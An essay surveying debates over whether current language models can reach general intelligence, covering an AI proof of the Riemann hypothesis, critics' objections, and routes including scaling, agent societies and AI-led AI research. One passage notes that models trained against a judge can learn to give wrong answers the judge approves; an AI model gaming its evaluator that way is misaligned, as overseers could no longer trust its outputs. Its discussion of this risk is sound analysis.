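A proof can establish that something is true without explaining why. For example, a computer can prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n from 1 to a million by checking each one. One can also prove it by factoring n³ − n into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product must be a multiple of 6. Both proofs are correct, but only the second explains why the claim is true. It also shows that the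 claim holds for whole numbers beyond a million.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians need proofs of the second kind. They think people should be able to understand and share a proof, so that each person can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. Seventeen million lines of Lean do not meet this standard. Marcus adds that, as far as he had heard two days after the announcement, the proof had produced no new techniques or concepts.

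Mathematicians had this argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map. Appel and Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and many mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying. Half a century later, nobody has a proof that people can easily check by hand.

The Riemann proof may turn out differently, because it contains ideas that people can discuss. Alpöge could describe the chain of theta lifts in a sentence and relate it to Stepanov's method. This suggests that Marcus was too quick to doubt that the proof contained anything new. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain the new ideas, and Alpöge expects mathematicians to shorten the proof enormously. Aaronson thinks that extracting the ideas will take years. Yates compares the proof to Move 37, which AlphaGo played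 against Lee Sedol. Commentators at first thought the move might be a mistake, but Go players later learned from it.

De Toffoli and Duede are concerned with what mathematicians have gained, whereas Deutsch's claim is about what the system did. A physicist who wrote a correct theory in a private code and then died would have created an explanation, even though nobody else could understand it. So the length of the Lean code doesn't prove that Claude lacked understanding. A sufficiently lucky search could also produce correct code, so correctness doesn't prove understanding either. The best evidence about understanding is the reasoning that led to the proof, and so far Alpöge's recollections are the main public account of it.

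On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of an alternative proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Experts could follow his ideas, which none of them could do with the AI proof, but the AI proof was the only one they could rely on.

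### Who chose the problem?

Deutsch told Altman that a model's solution to quantum gravity would convince him if the model could explain how it had found the solution and why it had picked the problem. OpenAI's model goes a long way towards meeting the first condition with the May result, since its reasoning records what it tried and why. It does not meet the second, because it did not pick the problem. OpenAI gave it a collection of Erdős's problems as a test, and this was one of them.

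People chose the problems in the other cases too. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. Alpöge also chose the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude tried and failed to prove in August. Claude came closest to finding its own problem during that attempt, when it recognised that it had found something else worth knowing. According to Anthropic, it then volunteered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is some evidence that Claude can judge what is interesting, though it was still working on a request.

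But creating an explanation does not require choosing the problem. Andrew Wiles found Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book when he was ten and proved it three decades later. The problem was more than 300 years old, but that did not make his proof less creative. Many doctoral students also make discoveries about questions their supervisors gave them. Deutsch's second condition tests whether a system is a person with interests of its own. A system might fail that test and still create explanations, although Deutsch thinks that being a person and being able to create explanations always go together.

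Developers also give models little opportunity to choose their own problems. A company that pays for computation usually wants an answer to a particular question, so the way people use models partly explains why they don't choose problems freely. To find out more, someone would have to give a model time and resources without a task, then see whether it kept returning to questions that others came to find important.

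The exchange with Altman is somewhat at odds with Deutsch's 2019 argument against testing for AGI by a standard set in advance. Quantum gravity avoids part of this difficulty, since nobody can specify the solution beforehand and physicists would judge the explanation on its merits. But Altman chose the example and Deutsch agreed to it, so they did set a standard in advance. If a company now told a model to solve quantum gravity and the model succeeded, it would fail Deutsch's condition because the company had asked. It would be strange to conclude that the model's theory was no evidence of its ability to explain.

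### Outside mathematics

The evidence is much thinner in physics and biology. Marcus gives a plausible reason. Mathematicians can check a proof mechanically with Lean, but researchers in most other subjects have nothing like it, so reliable rewards for training are scarcer. He also points out that hundreds or thousands of people spent years writing the more than two million lines of mathematics in Mathlib, which would be of little help in biology or business.

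Models may not always need a proof checker to make discoveries. OpenAI says its May result came from a general-purpose model that it had not trained specially for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. Human mathematicians checked the result afterwards. While working, the model had to detect its own errors, an ability that biologists and physicists also need.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, AI's best-known success in biology, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Biologists use these shapes to work out how proteins function, but AlphaFold does not explain how a protein folds. It is a limited but very useful version of Deutsch's oracle.

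Google's AI co-scientist, a group of LLM agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, made an early attempt at a biological explanation. In 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it why certain pieces of DNA turn up in many species of bacteria. These pieces build shells like those of viruses but cannot infect a cell without a tail. Within two days the system suggested that they use tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria. Penadés's team had reached the same conclusion after years of experiments but had not yet published it.

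The system's answer was a real explanation, since it describes what the pieces of DNA do and why they spread. But the team had already published much of the mechanism in 2023, including the use of viral tails, so the remaining step was fairly short. Penadés also knew which question to ask because he had already answered it. The case is therefore weaker evidence of originality than the counterexample to Erdős, where the experts had expected the opposite answer.

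Quantum gravity would be a much harder test than any of these. Physicists have no proof checker for theories about the world, and experiments can rarely reach the conditions in which quantum theory and gravity both matter. A model would have to judge rival theories largely by how well they explain what physicists already know. Models have found explanations in mathematics, where the basic concepts and the standard of proof already exist, but a theory of quantum gravity may require new concepts of space and time.

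## What do other critics say the present route lacks?

Many researchers doubt that the present route leads to general intelligence, for reasons unrelated to Popper. Most name a specific ability they think is missing, so we can check how far developers have since supplied it. An older objection is broader and closer to Deutsch's.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising the claims of AI's founders. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he found a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", as quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018). He later described a "first-step fallacy" behind the optimism, the assumption that AI research has been moving along a continuum with full AI at the end, so that every improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was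 like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is to treat progress on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and GPT-3, which people had hailed as steps towards much more general AI. But a program may succeed through a shortcut that works only for its particular task, as Watson did when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Marcus once said that about 99 per cent of the show's answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, so the program mainly had to find the right page. A person needs broad knowledge and a good grasp of language to win, but Watson's victory was poor evidence that it had either.

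Mitchell thinks the real obstacle is the lack of common sense. She uses the term to mean what infants seem to know about space, time, causes, objects and other people, and the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies. In 2021 she wrote that deep-learning systems often could not apply what they had learned to new situations.

Of her three examples, Deep Blue and Watson led to little that was more general, but GPT-3 led to more general systems, because developers improved the same kind of system until it could do far more tasks, including some unfamiliar ones. The fallacy is real, since a single impressive feat is weak evidence of generality, but a success can still be a first step.

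The comparison with the monkey also leaves room for an AI system to contribute something to AGI without being a small AGI itself. No monkey would have reached the Moon by climbing higher, but astronauts used hands and eyes that primates probably evolved for life in the trees.

Mitchell concludes that AI must move from alchemy to a scientific understanding of intelligence, which sounds much like Deutsch's demand for a theory. But she also quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who pointed out in 1977 that the alchemists' practical experience gave later chemists a lot of data. Today's models could be useful in the same way.

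### Yann LeCun: predicting what actions will do

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. Like Zahavy, he thinks AI needs world models, which can predict the effects of possible actions so that a system can compare them before choosing one. In an April 2026 lecture, he said the idea that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

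His main reason is that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. That may be true of most children, but children born blind also acquire common sense, so the quantity of visual data can't be what matters.

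LeCun has previously underestimated what models can learn from text. In 2022 he said that no LLM, however powerful, would learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, because nobody writes such things down. Models were soon answering questions of this kind correctly. By October 2026 he conceded that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics, which he attributed to their predictable sequences. He pointed instead to robots, which still can't do what a ten-year-old can do without any training, and to the lack of fully self-driving cars (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

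His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video of a street can continue in countless ways, and a model that predicts every pixel uses much of its capacity on leaves and reflections. A JEPA model converts each image into a set of numbers that represent its content, and predicts only the next set. To plan, a robot receives a picture of the goal. The software then tries out many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one with the smallest:

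distance = |predicted numbers after the actions − numbers for the goal picture|

This is much faster than generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives about 16 seconds per action for one such model, compared with about 4 minutes for planning in pixels. The models also improve with size, as LLMs did. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of them on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and found that prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation. Models with at least two billion weights kept the gripper closed after picking something up, whereas smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

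Planning further ahead is harder. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested several of these models on simulated tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps. When the models predicted five steps ahead, they reliably distinguished good actions from random ones only if the target was five to ten steps away. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range.

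When the researchers replaced the model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, success still fell from 92 to 41 per cent as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The planner selects actions that bring the scene closer to the goal, but a robot may first have to move its gripper away from the goal to get a good hold. With the learned model, the planner reached distant goals in 23 per cent of attempts when it planned without feedback, 47 per cent when the model predicted as far as the goal, and 76 per cent when it received nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration.

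That fits Deutsch's point about the oracle rather well. Even with perfect predictions, the robot needed somebody else to supply the intermediate situation to aim for. A better way of scoring plans may help. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), a real robot succeeded in 94 of 100 trials when the world model itself scored the plans, compared with 60 using the older distance measure.

Developers have therefore given robots part of what LeCun asks for, mostly for short tasks. They have made more progress in digital settings than he acknowledges. He said in April that almost no AI agents could predict the outcomes of their actions, but by September GPT-6 Astra was writing small programs to predict what would happen in ARC Prize's games. Although the games are far simpler than a kitchen, an LLM wrote those programs without the new architecture that he thinks is necessary.

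### Richard Sutton: learning that doesn't stop

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in June 2025 that people generate new knowledge through experience, while LLMs learn from a fixed stock of human text and images. He illustrated this with a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys. An LLM can use what somebody tells it during a conversation, but its weights do not change, so it retains nothing from it afterwards unless a program has saved notes.

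Continuing the training creates another problem. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training that improves its German can damage its French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Networks that train for a long time can also lose the ability to learn anything new. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that Sutton regards this failure to learn continually as the main problem with today's systems.

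He proposes an agent called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, in which every component keeps learning. Amii's *The OaK Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 talk, describes how it would form new abstractions. Suppose a robot's sensors respond differently when a door is open. The agent makes opening a door a subtask and learns a way to do it. It then learns to predict what happens after a door opens, so it can treat "open the door" as a single step in a longer plan. OaK is so far mainly a design, but if this process worked on a large scale, the agent would produce the subgoals that an expert had to give the robots in Alrasheed and colleagues' experiment.

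Sutton is less dismissive of LLMs than summaries of his view usually suggest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, says he thinks LLMs are a dead end, but that is the wording of the host, Dwarkesh Patel. By August 2026, Sutton had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, and was saying in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, his group's method of resetting a few little-used units while a network trains. The published experiments mostly show that the method preserves a network's ability to learn new things, which is different from remembering old ones.

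Developers have not yet built this ability in the form Sutton wants. Agents can partly make up for its absence by keeping notes and preserving their earlier reasoning, which helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal in ARC Prize's games. These records seem a much weaker substitute for what a person learns in five years at a job, because nobody could write most of that down.

### François Chollet: did LLMs hold AGI back?

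Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills from little experience, and he thought LLMs were poor at this despite having plenty of skill. In 2024 he said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He complained that OpenAI had led companies to stop publishing their most advanced research, and that LLMs had drawn attention and money away from every other idea.

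Chollet goes further than Deutsch, who likes the direction LLMs are taking and only denies that it leads to AGI. Chollet describes how better chatbots could delay AGI by keeping talented people from working on anything else. This claim is hard to test because nobody knows what those people would have discovered. The boom has also paid for computing power that researchers with other ideas can use.

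Chollet soon changed his assessment of the technology. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test, he called the result an important advance in adapting to new tasks. Developers have since improved LLMs and, judging by scores on the harder versions of the test, largely given them the ability to adapt to unfamiliar puzzles and games, though not as efficiently as his definition requires.

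### Gary Marcus: rules that apply to anything

Marcus thinks neural networks need help from symbols, by which he means explicit rules containing variables. For example, English speakers can add "-ed" to a verb they have never heard. If somebody writes that Yeltsin out-Gorbacheved Gorbachev, readers understand at once, though the verb doesn't sound like any they know. The networks Marcus studied as a student in the 1990s relied on similarity to known verbs, so they had trouble with such cases.

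In 1998 he reduced the problem to a very simple rule, f(x) = x. He trained a network to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit. The network learned to copy new numbers with that ending but failed on numbers with the other one. Because the last digit never varied in training, nothing had linked the last digit of the input to the last digit of the output. A person who saw the same examples would normally guess that the rule was to copy.

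In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene available by May 2026, Marcus said that networks still break down outside the range of their training examples. He argued that most recent progress had come from the "harness", the ordinary software around an LLM, such as loops, conditional instructions and programs that run Python code. This harness, he said, "is really symbolic AI".

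This criticism has some merit. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on Lean, which is a symbolic system. A model that can write and run a one-line program for copying numbers also has a way around the 1998 problem, whether or not its network could solve it alone. But AI companies have been adding symbolic tools. If those tools were the missing part, their success supports the present route as developers now follow it, and counts only against the idea that bigger networks alone would be enough.

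Marcus's account of recent progress also leaves out some important cases, such as OpenAI's model disproving Erdős's conjecture without special tools for searching through proofs. But models still answer a question correctly and then fail a nearly identical one, as one would expect from a system that hasn't grasped the general rule. So developers have supplied symbolic tools, but not the dependable generalisation that Marcus wanted the symbols for. In October 2025 he wrote in *The Grand AGI Delusion* that "We aren't close to AGI".

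### Alison Gopnik: exploring without a task

Mitchell suggested that AI researchers study how young children acquire common sense. She noted that Turing had proposed something similar in 1950, when he asked why not try to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who has spent her career studying how children learn, explains the limits of AI in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) through stories about a golem, a digital child and a pot of stone soup.

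Gopnik has argued that an LLM's apparent intelligence comes from the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers. She compares this to the folk tale "Stone Soup", in which visitors offer to make soup from a stone and the villagers end up providing the vegetables. Her argument resembles Deutsch's about the walking robot, and has the same difficulty explaining discoveries that none of those people had made.

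Her more distinctive point is that children learn what causes what by exploring, as when they press, drop and take apart whatever they find. In 2023 she and her colleagues asked children, adults and LLMs how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot has a round base to draw around. Most children and adults chose the teapot, while the models of that time did less well.

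GPT-6 Astra's results in ARC Prize's newest games show that AI can now explore a small world efficiently when someone gives it one. A child in a room full of objects also decides which ones are worth investigating, without being told to investigate anything. The games can't show whether a model would do that.

### Demis Hassabis: one or two more breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepts several of these criticisms but rejects LeCun's view that large foundation models, the broad class that includes LLMs, are a dead end. In January 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz that he was sure these models would be a key component of AGI. He said AGI would probably also need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning, and that a technique for changing a model as it gains experience "has not been cracked yet". Kantrowitz reports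 in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* that Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away.

In 2025 Hassabis also stressed consistency. He thought it absurd that a system could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in school mathematics. Developers have partly fixed this, but even the best models still fail some of the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues collected. Planning has also improved somewhat, since agents can work through engineering jobs lasting several days. Of the items on his list, continual learning has progressed the least.

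Hassabis's standard for AGI is that it must have every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so it should be able to invent a theory comparable to general relativity. He said that today's systems were nowhere near this, however many Erdős problems they solved, because proposing a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than settling one. OpenAI's disproof in May and the Riemann proof in November came later, but neither would meet his standard, because people had supplied both conjectures.

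Hassabis's example is very close to the solution of quantum gravity that Deutsch agreed would convince him, but Hassabis expects to achieve this by building on existing models.

### How far these critics agree with Deutsch

The critics agree that scaling up LLMs is unlikely to be enough, but they disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants developers to combine networks with explicit rules. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. LeCun would replace the LLM at the centre of the system, while Hassabis would keep it. We therefore can't count their doubts as independent confirmations of one theory.

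Their theories don't resemble Deutsch's either. Each of them expects a better architecture or training method to supply what is missing. Sutton sees inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck, according to the blogger galtay's summary of his 2025 keynote. In one respect Sutton is further from Deutsch than the LLM companies are, because he wants an agent to get its knowledge from experience and reward, and Deutsch thinks no mind gets its knowledge that way. Gopnik is closer to Deutsch because she admires free exploration, but she has often used Bayes' rule to explain how children learn, and Deutsch denies that the rule can produce a new idea.

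They also disagree with Deutsch about measurement. Deutsch thinks researchers go wrong by training a system to meet a measure. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes replacing AGI with a measurable goal, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. The paper calls the ability to measure progress one of the strongest causes of progress. Chollet likewise designed a series of tests to guide the field.

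Goldfeder and colleagues even deny that human beings are general. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, would lose to an ordinary chess program. They argue that people are good at the tasks that mattered in their evolution and don't notice how many other tasks they can't do. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited amounts of these, so people can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

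Deutsch sides with Hassabis here. He would say that Carlsen loses because the computer is faster, and that people can understand how the program works because people wrote it. This answers the chess example, since someone can be worse at a task and still understand it, but it doesn't prove that people can understand everything.

The critics could therefore be right about the limits of LLMs even if Deutsch is wrong about AI. If LeCun's world models or Sutton's agents developed into people through ordinary engineering guided by tests, progress in AI would have been progress towards AGI. To defend his position, Deutsch would have to argue that one of their inventors had found the missing philosophical idea without recognising it.

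## By what routes could present AI lead to general intelligence?

People who expect present AI to lead to AGI disagree about how. Developers could keep scaling up models and their training, add abilities that the models lack, or combine many AI agents into a group that can do more than any of its members. They could also hand AI research over to AI systems and let them find whatever is missing. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists much the same possibilities for the later step from AGI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that developers will pursue them in parallel and put more effort into new methods if scaling reaches a ceiling.

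### More computation and more training

Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for scaling in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from 2019. He observed that building human knowledge into AI programs had repeatedly helped at first, but that general methods able to use more computation had eventually done better. Chess programmers who tried to capture how grandmasters think lost out to deep search in 1997. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods, which later gave way to neural networks. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning.

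Deutsch could agree with some of this. He worried that people would credit the walking robot with knowledge its programmer had put there, and Sutton advises putting in less. But in all of Sutton's examples, the results can be scored. A game has a winner and a transcript is right or wrong, so researchers could use extra computation to get better results. The essay's history provides much less evidence about work that nobody knows how to score. Sutton also counts the text that LLMs learn from as human knowledge, so he does not regard their success as a clear example of his lesson.

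In 2021 Sutton, David Silver (who had led the AlphaGo project) and two other researchers published "Reward is enough", which proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. One of its examples is a kitchen robot that earns reward only for cleanliness. To earn as much as possible, the robot has to tell dirty plates from clean ones, remember where things go, avoid breaking them, and perhaps persuade the children to make less mess. Nobody needs to train these abilities separately, because they all serve the one goal.

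This describes what a very good reward maximiser would be like, but not how long a system would take to become one. Hassabis gave an example of how slow this can be in an interview published by McDowell (2026). DeepMind's first game-playing system had to learn Pong from only the 20,000 pixels on the screen. For what felt like six months it did not win a single point, and Hassabis wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, then several, and then whole games. A system learns nothing from reward until it sometimes succeeds, and although it will eventually hit the ball by moving the bat at random, it will not produce a theory of gravity by typing at random.

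Training on human text largely solves this problem. A model that has learned from many proofs will occasionally get a hard problem right, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever worked. This is the strongest case for scaling, because a model that starts from what people wrote can go beyond it through reinforcement learning. The method has worked very well in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In subjects without such checks, the reward has to depend on the judgment of a person or another model, and a system can learn to give wrong answers that the judge approves.

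A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) questions whether prediction and reward are enough when older and messier systems also influence how people learn and what they want.

Deutsch addresses this route directly in his writings by denying that rewards can put ideas into a mind. He would probably add that the kitchen robot could never decide that a spotless kitchen is not worth the trouble. But to keep the kitchen clean, the robot might have to explain why the drain keeps blocking. As with Pinker's machine of 1900, a fixed final goal would not obviously prevent it from finding that explanation.

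### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Some people think scaling has already succeeded. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes them as two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

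They assume that people have general intelligence, although nobody is good at everything, and ask for machines to be held to the same standard. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes their evidence, which includes a Turing test in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. They also cite gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

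Their demand for fairness is reasonable. People don't call a neighbour unintelligent for being unable to do physics, and a critic who names a new requirement after every success is not testing a theory. Engineers designed LLMs and trained them to predict text, but they understand only part of what a network has learned, just as biologists know how natural selection works without knowing how a brain thinks. The objection that the comparison wrongly treats both people and LLMs as black boxes is therefore weak.

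A bigger problem is that the verdict depends on which tests one counts. A model can pass for a human in a short conversation and still fail at most freelance projects. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. The proposals it lists include Turing's imitation game and a set of ten varied tasks chosen by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence.

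Deutsch would not accept passing a Turing test as proof of general intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he wrote that getting better at pretending to think is not the same as getting closer to thinking. He cares about where the knowledge in the answers came from, which a judge can't discover from the conversation alone.

### Adding memory and other missing parts

Hassabis is the best-known advocate of keeping today's models and adding what they lack, above all the ability to go on learning. Developers could try a simple version of this with familiar methods. Suppose an agent works in a firm's accounts department and keeps a record of its tasks and the corrections it receives. Each night, a program trains a copy of the model on that record, mixed with older material so that the copy retains its earlier abilities. If the copy passes tests on both old and new tasks, it replaces the model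 in the morning. The hard part is repeating this for years without gradually damaging the model.

Even a small addition can make a big difference, as when preserving GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning let it master ARC Prize's games.

Memory might also help AI systems imagine things that have never happened. McDowell recounts that Hassabis, in his doctoral research, showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, had also lost the ability to imagine rich scenes. If an AI system used the same mechanism to remember and to imagine, improving its memory might make it better at the kind of thought experiment that Zahavy credits for general relativity. But a neural network stores what it learns quite differently from a brain, so the two abilities may not be connected in it.

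The case of another patient, Henry Molaison, gives a reason to doubt that memory is what separates current models from AGI. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new long-term memories but kept much of what he had learned before, a little like an LLM after training. He could still hold a conversation, make jokes and do crosswords, and Deutsch would hardly deny that he was a person.

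This route also assumes that developers can work out what is missing. They mainly look for where models fail and build something to prevent each failure. This is a sensible way to improve performance, but if general intelligence depends on something that no performance test reveals, they will never find it this way. Deutsch makes this objection when he says that adding "predetermined functionalities" will not make an AI general. He doesn't seem to have discussed continual learning specifically. Since he told Patel that people can add to their own memory, he would presumably say that continual learning helps a person to think but does not make a program a person.

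### Groups of agents

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. They say that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" (quoted in Neely, *Agent networks*, 2026), because several models, memory stores and pieces of software combine temporarily to do its work. They expect such a network's intelligence to lie mostly in its rules, procedures and feedback, much as a court can work well under many different judges.

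Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, explain why this might work. They think human intelligence has never belonged only to individuals. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it, and writing and bureaucracy extended this. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system he worked in functioned more intelligently than he did.

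Evans and colleagues see something similar inside single models. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models' written reasoning came to include more exchanges between different points of view, with questions and corrections. They report that strengthening this internal conversation improved accuracy on hard problems. They want developers to go further and use a century of research on human teams to design groups of agents with a division of labour and organised disagreement. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

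Some of this resembles Popper's view that science owes its objectivity to scientists criticising one another rather than to any individual's impartiality. But a group gains much less from criticism if its members all make the same mistakes. Suppose 11 agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 agents about 98 per cent. If they are copies of one model and all fail on the same questions, the vote will be right 60 per cent of the time however many there are. The best model's errors in Kelly and colleagues' exam were mostly of this second kind. Using several different models would help if they have not all learned the same errors from the same text.

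Bratton and colleagues include people and institutions in their networks, and Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop. But any group that includes people already contains general intelligence, so the group's generality may come from them. To show that agents can produce general intelligence together, researchers would need a group without people that creates explanations none of its members could create alone. The agents that rediscovered the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture come fairly close, though people gave them the problem. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that researchers understand very little about how new abilities emerge in such groups.

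Deutsch does not appear to have answered this argument, but his view that prehistoric cultures suppressed new ideas suggests a reply. He therefore agrees that how a group is organised makes an enormous difference. But on his account, a good society releases creativity that its members already have, so it would not follow that good organisation can create this ability in members who lack it.

### AI that does AI research

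If AGI requires a new idea, as Deutsch believes, AI could still lead to it by finding that idea or by helping people to find it. The usual argument is that each model helps to build a better successor, which then does more of the next round of research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers creativity a key factor in how fast this could happen. At the start of 2026 he thought AI had not yet shown creativity in a major way, but by October he was impressed by its progress in mathematics and saw signs of similar progress in AI research.

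Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how far the loop has already gone. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a task means roughly doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

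A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the degree of automation. The evaluator found no work that Claude did entirely on its own, but the share that Claude led rose to 26 per cent from under 1 per cent in February. Because the evaluator was also Claude, the exact figure is doubtful, though only an enormous grading error could account for the whole rise. The estimate also measures who does the work, which may differ from who has the ideas.

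METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to establish how much difference this makes. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding nineteen months (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

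If AI caused 60 per cent of the increase when research progress doubled, it made research about 1.4 times as fast, not twice as fast. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without AI would have been 1.4, and 2 ÷ 1.4 is about 1.4. That fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports.

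Much of the work AI does is skilled execution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a short prompt to find suitable settings, choose the processors and run Luna's later training. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI method improved a piece of code used in AlphaFold by more than 15 per cent over the best human versions. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best people, "but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a human invention from 2024 that changed how a network adjusts its weights and cut the training time of a small language model from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

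### Tests of original research

AI now does very well at designing experiments when someone else has chosen the problem. Clark describes TasteVal, a test with eight tasks from AI development, in which a model designs experiments, interprets the results and decides what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline set by 24 experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. Its advantage was equivalent to 2.3 times as much computing power, though the margin of error extends from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

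Anthropic's own comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the models had to beat people only at moments when people had chosen badly. Anthropic showed models the records of real research sessions and asked for the next step. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that each record stopped just before the researcher took a wrong turn. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the success rate rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic itself cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the judgement to choose which problems matter most.

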